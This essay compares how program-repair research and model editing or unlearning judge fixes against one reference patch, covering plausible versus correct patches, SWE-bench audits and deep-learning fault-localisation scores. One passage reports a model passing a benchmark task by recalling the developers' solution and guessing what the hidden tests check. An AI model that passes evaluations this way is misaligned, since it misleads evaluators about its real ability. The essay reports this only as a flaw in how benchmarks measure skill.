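# Judging model edits and unlearning against a single reference: what program repair suggests

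## Fixing programs and changing trained models

Automated program repair tools write fixes for faulty programs. In machine learning, researchers use model editing and unlearning to change a trained AI model so that it gives a new answer to some question or can no longer help with some dangerous task. In all three areas, researchers often judge whether a change succeeded by comparing it with one particular change already known to be good. It is easier to see how this comparison can go wrong by looking at program repair, because people can read a program.

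### The repair loop

A repair tool starts from a program and a set of tests. Each test runs the program on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury (2019), in *Automated Program Repair*, explain the division of labour: failing tests point to the bug, and passing tests mark behaviour that the fix must leave alone. Their teaching example is a function that takes the three sides of a triangle and returns its type. A simplified version, with a mistake in the third line, looks like this:

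```
if (a <= 0 || b <= 0 || c <= 0)  return INVALID;
if (a == b && b == c)            return EQUILATERAL;
if (a == b || b == c)            return ISOSCELES;
return SCALENE;
```

An isosceles triangle has two equal sides, but the third line compares only two of the three possible pairs of sides. The function therefore returns SCALENE for sides 2, 3 and 2. A test whose expected output is ISOSCELES fails, which starts the repair loop.

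The next step is fault localisation, which means finding the part of the program that causes the failure. Tools usually rank lines of code by how likely they seem to contain the fault, often by comparing the lines that failing tests run with the lines that passing tests run. Here the tests on invalid and equilateral triangles pass and return before the third line, so the last two lines rank higher than the first two. The ranking hardly matters for four lines of code, but real software has an enormous number of possible edits, and most repair tools depend on localisation to reduce that number, as *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) explains.

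Then the tool writes a candidate patch. GenProg, an early tool, changes the code semi-randomly and keeps the variants that pass more tests. Many tools of this type borrow code from elsewhere in the same program, which would not help much with the triangle program because the missing comparison `a == c` appears nowhere in it. Another tool, SemFix, instead replaces the suspect condition with an unknown function of the three sides and works out from the tests what that function must return: true for the sides 2-2-3, 3-2-2 and 2-3-2, and false for 2-3-4. It then looks for an expression that fits. More recent tools use a language model to write much of the patch. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025, since updated) covers 66 such systems released up to April 2026. Some rely on a model with extra training in repair, some on a well-built prompt, and some on a fixed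 sequence of steps set by a designer. Others let the model choose what to do next.

Finally, the tool runs the tests on the patched program and discards any patch that fails one. *ComPass* (2026) describes the same workflow of localisation, generation and validation, so the steps have stayed the same although patch generation has changed a great deal. A patch that passes all the tests is plausible but not necessarily correct, because the tests cover only some of the inputs.

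Either of two patches fixes the triangle function. One extends the condition in the third line to `a == b || b == c || a == c`. The other leaves the third line unchanged and adds `if (a == c) return ISOSCELES;` below it. The two patched programs give the same answer for every input, though the patches differ in location and text.

Even a serious bug can be fixed in more than one way. Heartbleed was a security hole in the encryption library OpenSSL, which copied data out of memory without checking the length a message claimed to have. The developers' patch leaves the function early if the claimed length is too great. A repair tool's patch instead adds a length condition to the branch that does the copying. Le Goues and colleagues class the two as functionally equivalent and remark that a bug may have any number of patches.

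### Weights that nobody wrote

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, also runs as a program, but its code explains little of what it does. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that the code multiplies and adds to turn text into a prediction of the next word. Developers start with random weights, run the model over a vast quantity of text, and let an algorithm repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The trained model can translate, write code and recall facts, though no engineer put any of those abilities in by hand. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the strategies that a model learns this way "arrive inscrutable" to its developers.

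A model's weights also differ from a database, which keeps one record per fact. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, describe knowledge as spread over very many weights, with different facts sharing the same weights, so a change meant for one fact can disturb others. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, contrast deep-learning systems, meaning neural networks with many layers, with ordinary programs, whose source code holds their decision logic. A deep-learning system's logic depends on the network's structure, the training settings, the data and even the software framework that ran the training, so there is no single line of code to correct.

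### Changing a fact, removing a capability

People still want to correct these models. Some facts a model learns are wrong because its training text was wrong, and others go out of date, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out. Model editing means changing a trained model's weights so that a chosen fact or behaviour changes and the rest does not.

The field's standard example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). GPT, an early family of OpenAI models, completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues edit the weights so that the model answers "Paris". They use false facts because the training text is unlikely to have contained them, so if the model gives the new answer, the edit almost certainly caused it. The edited model should also place the Space Needle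 in Paris when the question is worded differently, and its answers about unrelated things should stay the same. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) similarly describes the general aim as updating particular facts with the least possible effect on the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge or capabilities, without retraining it from the start. Early interest came from privacy law, which gives people a right to have their data deleted. The targets have since widened. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) includes both dangerous knowledge and the habit of producing toxic language, and treats the two as different problems. The alternative to unlearning is to delete the offending text from the training data and train a new model. *LACUNA* (Boglioni,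 Rousset and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most straightforward solution but rules it out because of its cost.

The best-known example for a hazardous capability is in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Li and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or mount a cyberattack, while keeping ordinary biology and computer science. The model should still be able to explain what mitochondria do or what ransomware is, but it should do no better than guessing on questions about reverse genetics, the laboratory protocols for reconstructing viruses. To measure this, they assembled 4,157 multiple-choice questions. Publishing an exam on actual weapon-building would have been hazardous, so the questions cover precursors, neighbouring topics and components of the dangerous material. The score is therefore a proxy, and a low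 score is more informative than a high one. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge that an attacker needs, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together.

Developers have other ways to deal with such knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) sorts them by what they modify: refusal training changes a model's outputs, unlearning changes its weights, and filtering changes the data before training begins. Users can get around refusals with clever prompts, and Li and colleagues warn that users can restore filtered knowledge by training the model further. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue for filtering on the ground that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. But filtering can't be applied to a model that has already been trained. Unlearning is the option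 that tries to change what a trained model contains, though a model that stops giving an answer may still contain it.

Unlearning requires two sets of examples. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should be removed, such as papers on enhancing viruses or questions and answers about a private person's phone number. The retain set holds examples on which the model's behavior should not change. Definitions of the retain set vary somewhat. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) formally defines it as all the training data outside the forget set, and the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had been trained only on that data. Boglioni and colleagues use a set of harmless questions and answers to keep the model useful. They also want the unlearning to carry over to paraphrases of the forget-set questions and to take less compute than retraining.

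Removing target knowledge from a model conflicts with keeping the rest, especially where useful and dangerous knowledge are closely related. Vaccine researchers and bioterrorists, for example, draw on much of the same biology. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that harmful and harmless tasks share vocabulary, ways of reasoning and model weights, so an update aimed at one damages the other. An update that is too weak leaves the hazardous knowledge in place, while one that is too strong also removes a good deal of ordinary biology.

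### Two families of method

The most direct approach is to train against the forget set. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the loss on forget-set text, which makes that text less probable. However, the loss has no upper limit, and a model that keeps training this way can end up writing nonsense about everything. Developers therefore add ordinary training on the retain set and minimise $L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}$, where the number $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting counts relative to retaining. Negative preference optimisation, a variant that Shankar and colleagues describe, compares the probability of a forget-set answer with its probability under the original model, and changes the weights less once the new probability is far below the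 original. Other methods work on activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while producing an answer; *RULE* (2025) lists them as a separate line of research. One of these methods, CUT, which Li and colleagues built alongside their questions, pushes the activations on hazardous text in a chosen direction, away from their usual values, and keeps the model close to the original on harmless text.

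The other family first finds the weights or components of a model that hold a piece of knowledge or a capability, a step called localisation, and then changes only those. One example is ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues used to move the Space Needle. They run the model on the sentence about the Space Needle and record its activations. They run it again with random noise over the name, so that the model tends to lose the answer. Then they repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one recorded activation, to find which ones help bring "Seattle" back. These were in the middle layers of the network, and ROME edits one of those layers. It treats a matrix of weights $W$ in that layer as a lookup table, in which a vector $k$ stands for the subject and the output $Wk$ carries what the model has stored about it. ROME computes a vector $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then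 replaces $W$ with the matrix $\hat{W}$ that satisfies $\hat{W}k = v$ while disturbing the other entries least. All weights outside that matrix stay the same. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (November 2026) still treats this locate-then-edit approach as a major one for changing facts, and Boglioni and colleagues also count ROME and its successors among the methods for unlearning. Simpler versions skip the noise and pick out the weights to which the loss on the forget set is most sensitive.

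### One reference

Some software engineers already speak of repairing language models. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) describes its repairs as similar to model editing in method but very different in purpose. The more relevant similarity here is in how researchers judge the result. In program repair, they often compare other fixes with a reference patch, the fix that a developer actually made. If they compared the two triangle patches with the reference line by line, only the one the developer happened to write would pass. Humbatova and colleagues raise this concern about faulty deep-learning programs, where several changes to the training set-up may improve a network equally well but the benchmark lists only one.

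Researchers who change trained models also tend to score edits against a single result, the reference edit. It may be a set of weights to change, an answer to give, or a model to resemble, such as one trained without the forget set. Other results might sometimes do as well. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If they are right, two edits in different layers could both make a model place the Space Needle in Paris without changing anything else, and a score that required one particular layer would reject at least one of them. Does scoring edits by their likeness to one reference edit therefore mark good edits as failures?

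## Plausible, correct and equivalent patches

Program-repair researchers first had the opposite problem. Their early tools seemed to fix many bugs, but most of the fixes were wrong. Once researchers began comparing each fix with the developer's patch, they also had to worry about rejecting correct ones.

### What counts as a fix

A plausible patch passes the available tests. A correct patch "fixes and only fixes the bug", as Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018) define it in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*. Let $S(x)$ be the output the program should give on input $x$, and $P(x)$ the output it gives after the patch. A plausible patch has $P(x) = S(x)$ for every input $x$ in the test suite, at least in the parts of the output that the tests check. A correct patch has $P(x) = S(x)$ for every input the program may receive. Most software has no complete written specification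 of $S$, so people usually have to argue about correctness, while a machine can check plausibility.

An equivalent patch differs from the reference patch in text or location but serves the same purpose equally well. Under the strictest definition, its output $P(x)$ must equal the reference patch's output $R(x)$ for every input $x$. Researchers often accept a weaker match, and how weak varies between studies. They also use terms differently. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) call a patch correct if it passes the new tests for the bug and breaks none of the old ones, but such a patch is only plausible in the sense used here.

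The triangle function shows how a patch can be plausible but wrong. Suppose the isosceles tests use the sides 2-2-3, 3-2-2 and 2-3-2, and the scalene test uses 2-3-4. A tool could change the third line to `if (a == b || b == c || b > c)`, and every test would pass. But the patched function would call a 3-5-4 triangle isosceles, and it would still call a 3-2-3 triangle scalene.

### Wrong patches that pass

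GenProg, an early repair tool, was reported to have fixed 55 of 105 bugs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches behind that figure. Of 414 GenProg patches, 110 gave the right outputs on the test inputs, and only 5 were correct. Those 5 fixed 2 of the 105 bugs.

Many of the failures came from the test scripts' criteria for a pass. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which usually signals success, and did not check the image. The test script for PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's test set-up ran it on the patched version of PHP. A patch that crashed PHP could therefore crash the script as well, and the set-up counted the crash as a pass.

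Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 patches that did produce the right outputs amounted to deleting something, by removing a line or block or making the program return or exit early. Such a patch can pass the tests when one test triggers a faulty safety check and no other test needs the check. In libtiff, GenProg removed a badly written check for integer overflow, which brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can do little except delete functionality, to test how far deletion alone would go. It found correct patches for 3 bugs and plausible ones for 27, at least as many as GenProg or the two related tools in the study.

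Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the defect in each plausible but wrong patch, so this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's view of how similar two patches are. When they repaired the scripts, added these tests and ran GenProg again, it produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. After they added a test for each of those two bugs, GenProg produced no patches. But the benchmark itself was flawed, because 36 of its 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program did, so there was nothing to repair.

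The same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the problem by running patched programs on a second set of tests that the repair tools had not used. They collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six small assignments in a C course. GenProg and another tool, TrpAutoRepair, tried to repair these programs using tests that the instructor had written from the assignment text. The second set was mostly generated by software to cover every branch of the instructor's solution. The median patch from each tool passed all the tests used to build it and 75% of the second set. The mean pass rates on the second set were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair.

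A program that passes 75% of its unseen tests is still broken, so these averages make the tools look better than they are. When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools tended to break more than they repaired. The students' own fixes were no better in this respect. The programs were very short and written by beginners, so the exact percentages may not carry over to large software. But the results show that part of the problem is stopping as soon as the visible tests pass, which people also do.

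Tests can miss a wrong patch because they check too little of the output or because they try too few inputs, and Xiong and colleagues give an example of each. In a Java charting library, the method that draws a chart crashed when it had no data. Kali's Java version inserted `if (true) return;` at the top of the method, so it never drew anything again. All the tests passed because they checked only that nothing crashed. In the second example, a function that takes a list of strings to find in a text and a list of replacements crashed if an item in either list was missing. The developers' patch skips missing items. A tool called Nopol instead made the whole loop depend on `repeat`, an unrelated setting that happened to be true in every test that had passed before the patch and false in every test that had failed.

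Later tools improved on this record without closing the gap. Liu, Bissyandé and colleagues (2020), in *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair*, ran 16 repair tools on 395 real bugs in Java programs, with the same fault localisation for all, and counted both plausible and correct repairs. Five of the tools did as follows:

| Tool | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
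|---|---|---|
| TBar | 72 | 24 |
| SimFix | 68 | 25 |
| Kali-A | 65 | 3 |
| AVATAR | 57 | 19 |
| ACS | 22 | 17 |

The choice of standard changes the ranking as well as the totals. Kali-A, another Java version of the deletion tool, ranks third of the 16 on plausible patches but close to last on correct ones. ACS ranks near the bottom on plausible patches but fourth on correct ones. A researcher who scored by tests alone would conclude that deleting code repairs programs far better than ACS's search for the right condition.

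### Right patches that do not match

Liu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it was identical to the developer's, apart from spacing and comments, or had the same effect. The second criterion is needed because a purely textual comparison rejects trivial rewrites. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) gives the example of a patch with `if (b < a)` where the reference has `if (a > b)`. The paper notes that an exact-match score gives this patch zero, and that a tool with a real grasp of the code would produce many such variants.

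Researchers have tried several standards between exact match and passing the tests. *RepairLLaMA* (2023) reports four results: patches that pass all the tests, patches identical to the reference down to the spaces, patches with the same syntax tree (the structure that a compiler extracts from code, which ignores layout), and patches that experts judge equivalent. Two authors made the expert judgements separately, and a third settled disagreements. A syntax-tree comparison would still reject `if (b < a)`, because the two sides have changed places. The term "exact match" also has more than one meaning. In *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of programs that fail to compile, a patch is an exact match if the developer's change contains all of it, so the patch may be only part of the reference. People also judge whether each patch in *ComBench* keeps to the developer's intention.

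Such judgements used to rest on unwritten habits. Liu and colleagues tried to write them down by going through patches that the developers of six repair tools had labelled as correct. They published ten example rules for differences that do not count against a patch:

| Permitted difference from the developer's patch | Example |
|---|---|
| Another variable with the same value | A stored list in place of a call that returns it |
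| The same exception with another message | `NumberFormatException` with no text |
| A new object in place of a default value | `new String()` for `""` |
| An `if` statement in place of a one-line conditional | The two branches on separate lines |
| Code written out in place of a method call | Limits checked on the spot, where the developer calls a method that checks them |
| A value replaced without side effects | The original variable capped, where the developer caps a copy |
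| Cases listed separately | `x >= 0 && !(x == 0)` for `x > 0` |
| Useless code left in | A variable that the developer deleted |
| An earlier return | `return false` straight away, where the developer adds a condition to the last line |
| More checks for missing values | Extra conditions before an item is skipped |

Some of these pairs agree on every input, like the two ways of writing `x > 0`, but others do not. If a program shows its exception messages to the user, a patch with no message behaves differently from one with a helpful message. The rules therefore reflect which differences researchers are prepared to overlook, and they come from people labelling the output of their own tools, who had some reason to be generous. Liu and colleagues decline to call the remaining patches incorrect, since the rules miss some good ones, and they note that the developer's patch may itself be wrong.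 *MultiMend* (2025) still judges its patches by Liu and colleagues' criteria, with one author checking and a second consulted in doubtful cases.

Comparing a patch's location with that of the developers' fix is no more reliable than comparing its text. *Localizing Patch Points From One Exploit* (2020) describes a tool that suggests where to fix a security hole. In one case, a crafted mp3 file could make the Libming library read outside the permitted memory. The developers added a check just after the line that reads the file's sample rate. None of the tool's top five suggestions was at that spot, but a person could write an equivalent fix at one of them. A score based on the developers' location would have counted this result as a miss.

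### A pair of equivalent patches

A fault in GNU Binutils, a set of tools for inspecting and building programs, shows why the meaning of "equivalent" matters. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2017-9043* (2017), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue of security holes, a crafted file could crash the tool readelf by making it shift a number too far. Readelf packs a run of bytes from the file into one number, `val`, shifting each byte eight places further left than the last. Eight bytes fill a 64-bit number, so a ninth would have to be shifted 64 places. The C language leaves the result of that shift undefined, and readelf never checked how many bytes the file supplied.

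Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of tools that repair security holes, print the developers' patch next to one from a tool called VulnFix. Cut down to the lines that matter, the developers' version is:

```
unsigned long long val = 0;
if (bytes > sizeof (val)) {
  error ("corrupt name field ...");
  return FALSE;
}
```

VulnFix leaves the declaration of `val` alone and adds one line:

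```
unsigned long val = 0;
if (!(bytes <= 8)) exit (1);
```

The two patches have almost no text in common, but `bytes > sizeof (val)` and `!(bytes <= 8)` are true for exactly the same inputs because the developers' `val` takes up eight bytes. Both patched programs accept up to eight bytes and refuse nine or more. Hu and colleagues therefore call the patches semantically equivalent, and they add that a patch equivalent to the reference would not introduce new errors.

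The code supports a weaker claim. When the developers' version meets a bad file, it prints an explanation and returns to the code that called it, which can continue. VulnFix's version ends the whole program without printing a message. The developers also widened `val` from `unsigned long` to `unsigned long long`. Both types have eight bytes on most 64-bit Linux systems, but `unsigned long` has only four on many 32-bit systems, where VulnFix's patch would let through a run of five to eight bytes and the original fault would remain. So the two patches are equivalent for someone who wants to stop this crash on a 64-bit Linux machine, but not for someone who maintains Binutils for every system it runs on.

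### Why no program can settle it

Ugare and Chandra note that patch equivalence is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can correctly determine for every pair of patches whether they are equivalent. For any program $Q$, we can write two patches for some function, one that makes it return 0 immediately and one that makes it run $Q$ first and then return 0. These patches are equivalent exactly when $Q$ eventually stops. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore determine, for any program, whether it ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

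People can still prove equivalence for particular pairs of patches, such as the two good triangle patches in the previous section, which are easy to compare case by case. In real software, the more common obstacle is that nobody has written down which inputs are valid. Ugare and Chandra mention a year field that developers assume, without stating it, will be positive. If two patches behave differently only for negative years, they are equivalent only under that assumption, which appears nowhere in the code.

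Ugare and Chandra therefore use a criterion that a machine can check. Two patches are "equivalent modulo tests" if each test either passes for both or fails for both. This makes any two plausible patches equivalent. The bad triangle patch with `b > c` would be equivalent to the developer's, because both pass all four tests. The criterion suits Ugare and Chandra's purpose, which was to predict test results without running the tests, but it can't reveal a mistake that the tests miss.

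Reading the code is not a safe substitute either. One of their examples comes from Django, a framework for building websites, which printed two-digit years wrongly for dates before the year 1000. One patch contains `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]` and the other `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. Only the second patch works, because the file defines its own function called `format`, which expects a date and crashes when it receives a number. Anyone who knows Python but missed that definition would expect both patches to turn the year 476 into "76".

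### Both errors in current benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard measure of AI coding ability, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. It passes if its patch passes hidden tests, some of which the developers wrote alongside their own patch (the reference patch). The benchmark doesn't compare the two patches directly, but tests written to check the reference patch can require other patches to match its details.

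OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests passed only with particular implementation details, so they could reject patches that worked. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention.

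In one of the overly strict cases, a user of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for its diagrams to show the types that programmers write next to their variables. The developers' patch included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, although the description doesn't mention it. A model could make the diagrams show what the user wanted, call its function something else, and fail with an import error before any test checked a diagram. Liu and colleagues assumed that every correct patch is plausible. That holds only if the tests check nothing beyond what the fix is for, and these tests also require a particular function name.

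OpenAI chose problems on which o3 struggled, which would be more likely to have unfair tests, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

Overly strict tests also favour models that have memorised the reference patch. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and included a guess that the hidden tests would check for it. Because the pass relied on knowledge of the developers' solution, it is a poor measure of how well the model can repair software.

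OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published later in 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers in a separate review counted 249. Some tests were again too strict, while others covered so little of the requested feature that an unfinished patch could pass. The engineers named low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of all tasks, against 4.1% in the agents' review.

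The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had by then reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes came on broken tasks, either because the tests were too weak or because the model guessed or remembered what they required. The score also includes failures on tasks where a good patch could not pass. A fixed adjustment cannot correct such a score, because the errors run in both directions and affect models differently.

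### What maintainers would merge

Software maintainers hold patches to a stricter standard than passing the project's tests. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and were not told whether a person or a machine had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a reference patch can itself fail a second review. After an adjustment for this strictness, about half of the test-passing AI patches would still not have been merged.

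Some of the rejected half may still have been correct. The maintainers had to give a main reason for each rejection, and only some of the reasons concern correctness. A patch that leaves the reported problem unsolved, or solves it but damages other code, is wrong even though it passed the tests. Other patches were rejected for quality, because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Such a patch can be correct in the sense used here, and even equivalent to the reference. The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more patches that passed the tests but failed to do their job than its predecessor did, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. The models had one attempt each and could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and newer models may do better.

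The maintainers also examined 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. This result and OpenAI's 35.5% measure different things. OpenAI checked whether a problem's tests could reject good patches, and looked only at problems that o3 kept failing, while the maintainers checked whether the tests had actually rejected a good patch in a small, non-random sample. Wrongly rejected patches may well be rare across the benchmark but common among its hardest problems, where differences between the best models show up.

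### Looser scoring is not always fairer

Requiring less similarity to the reference reduces the number of good patches wrongly rejected, but it also lets in more bad patches that resemble the reference. Ugare and Chandra scored 200 patches by an AI agent, half of which passed the tests, on how closely their text resembled the developers' patches. The best similarity threshold they found classified 73% of the patches correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and they found it by trying values on the same 200 patches. Accuracy was limited because resemblance in the text is only loosely related to whether a patch works.

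Changing what the score measures can achieve more. In the pylint case, a fairer test would run the diagram tool normally and check its output for the types, regardless of the new function's name. Deleting the strict test would let in the good patches, but also patches that did nothing. Qi and colleagues' extra tests made the standard harder to meet without excluding any patch for being written differently from the developer's. A benchmark that accepts alternative fixes for faulty deep-learning programs likewise needs separate evidence that each alternative works.

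## One reference fix against many: the study of faulty deep-learning programs

For a deep-learning program, gathering that evidence takes a lot of computation, because the only way to find out whether a fix works is to train the network again. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical study of fault localisation techniques for deep neural networks*, did this for well over a thousand candidate fixes. They scored four diagnostic tools twice, once against the reference patch alone and once against the reference patch plus all the alternatives they had found. The best tool's main score rose from 0.33 to 0.55.

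The faults in this study are in settings the developer chooses before training, and every fix involves training a new network from scratch. The result is therefore not about ordinary code, where a patch takes effect as soon as the program runs, or about edits to an existing model's weights.

### What can go wrong before training

A typical program of this kind is short. It loads data, describes a network as a stack of layers, and specifies the training settings. With a bad setting, training often finishes without a crash but produces a network that gives poor answers. The table lists the main settings and the changes Humbatova and colleagues later tried when looking for alternative fixes.

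| Setting | What it controls | Changes tried |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | How far each training step moves the weights | Ten times larger or smaller |
| Epochs | How often training goes through the data | Twice or half as many |
| Batch size | How many examples go into each step | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 |
| Loss function | The measure of error that training lowers | Another standard function |
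| Optimiser | The rule that turns the error into a step | Another standard rule |
| Activation function | The formula that a layer applies to its results | Another standard formula |
| Initial values | The numbers that the network starts from | Another standard way to choose them |
| Layers | The depth of the network | One layer duplicated or deleted |
| Neurons | The width of a layer | Twice or half as many |

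The benchmark has 33 faulty programs. A tool called DeepCrime produced 17 of them by spoiling one setting in a working program, and the reference patch for each seeded fault restores the original setting. These 17 programs recognise handwritten digits, small photographs or speakers' voices, sort news stories by topic, or steer a simulated car. The other 16 faults are real ones from public sources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For these, the reference patch is the repair that came with the report, and it changes up to five types of setting at once.

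Reproducible real faults in deep-learning programs are scarce. Researchers could reproduce only 9 of the 58 faults in an existing collection, and a later review of 490 faults from five collections added only 7 more to the benchmark.

### Four tools and two scores

The four tools are meant to identify the type of setting that is at fault. DeepFD's developers broke working programs on purpose, recorded 160 statistics about how training went, and used these examples to train three classifiers to recognise five types of fault. DeepFD trains the faulty program 20 times and reports every type that any of the classifiers picks, so its lists tend to be long. DeepDiagnosis monitors training for symptoms, such as an error that stops falling, and links them to likely causes. Neuralint checks the program against 23 rules without training the network. UMLAUT combines training monitoring and program checks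 in ten rules of thumb.

UMLAUT recommended the softmax activation function for the last layer of 31 of the 33 programs, although 61% of those programs already used it there. Humbatova and colleagues removed such misleading suggestions before scoring, which favors the tools.

They used two standard scores. Let $L$ be the set of fault types that a tool names and $G$ the set of types that the reference patch changes. Then

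$$\text{recall} = \frac{|L \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|L \cap G|}{|L|}.$$

Recall is the share of the reference patch that the tool found, and precision is the share of the tool's list that belongs to the reference patch. In one Stack Overflow case, the reference patch changes the learning rate, the number of epochs, the loss function and an activation function. DeepFD listed the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of epochs. Two items appear in both, so DeepFD's recall is 2/4, or 0.5, and its precision is 2/3, or 0.67.

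Matching on fault type is a loose standard. DeepFD can report that the learning rate is wrong, but not whether to raise or lower it, and it can flag an activation function without naming the layer. When Humbatova and colleagues left out the five faults where the layer's identity mattered, DeepFD's recall against the single reference dropped from 0.33 to 0.20, about the same as Neuralint's and UMLAUT's.

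### The search for alternative fixes

The search starts from the faulty program and works outwards:

1. Train the faulty program ten times and average the accuracy of the ten networks. For programs that predict a number, use the average error instead.
2. Make every variant that differs from the program in one setting, and train each variant ten times.
3. Keep a variant for further search if its average is at least as good as that of the program it came from.
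4. Record it as an alternative fix if its average is at least as good as the reference patch's.
5. Take the five best of the kept variants and repeat from step 2 with each. Stop after 48 hours, or earlier if no variants remain.

The search found an average of 53 alternatives for each seeded fault and 20 for each real one. The three digit recognisers, which are small, supplied 701 of the 899 alternatives for seeded faults, and the median seeded fault had 19. The search found none for 11 of the 33 faults. Some may still exist, because the search had time to try only a few variants of programs that train slowly. In some cases it also could not reach the right setting. For example, the reference patch for one real fault changes, among other things, how the program prepares its data, which the search could not alter.

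"Equivalent" here meant equal or better average accuracy, a much weaker standard than the word can imply for patches to ordinary code. Two networks that each sort 82% of news stories correctly could disagree on as many as 36% of the stories. The averages are also noisy. A variant exactly as good as the reference patch will have a higher average over its ten runs only about half the time, and a slightly worse variant will sometimes pass by chance. Humbatova and colleagues marked the alternatives that beat the reference by a statistically significant margin, but they accepted the others as well.

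The larger problem is that the search never checks whether each change in a fix is needed. Suppose that restoring the initial values fixes a digit recogniser and that the batch size makes no difference. The search will record restoring the values as one fix, restoring them with a batch size of 64 as another, and restoring them with a batch size of 128 as a third, although all three are the same fix with or without a harmless addition. This probably explains part of the count for one digit recogniser, where all 291 variants the search kept also qualified as alternative fixes. The count can also include the reference patch. For one real fault, the alternatives differ from the reference in 0.9 settings on average, so at least one of them must differ in none.

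Still, some reference patches were weak. One Stack Overflow answer raised a network's accuracy only from 28% to 35%, and the 73 alternatives beat it by an average of almost 19 percentage points, so a tool that produced a different patch may well have been right. Humbatova and colleagues suggest that answers on the site sometimes give only a partial fix.

### Scores against many references

Humbatova and colleagues rescored each tool against the reference patch and all the alternatives, and took the highest recall that any of them gave:

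| Tool | Recall, one reference | Recall, all references | Precision, all references | Faults with higher recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 10 |
| Neuralint | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 8 |
| UMLAUT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 4 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 4 |

Two of the published figures need correcting. In the text, Humbatova and colleagues give the gain for UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis as 0.6, which must be a typo for 0.06, since neither tool ended above 0.25. DeepDiagnosis's starting value in the table, 0.15, follows from the corrected gain. In the abstract, they give DeepFD's precision as 0.37, but in their results that is the average for the real faults only.

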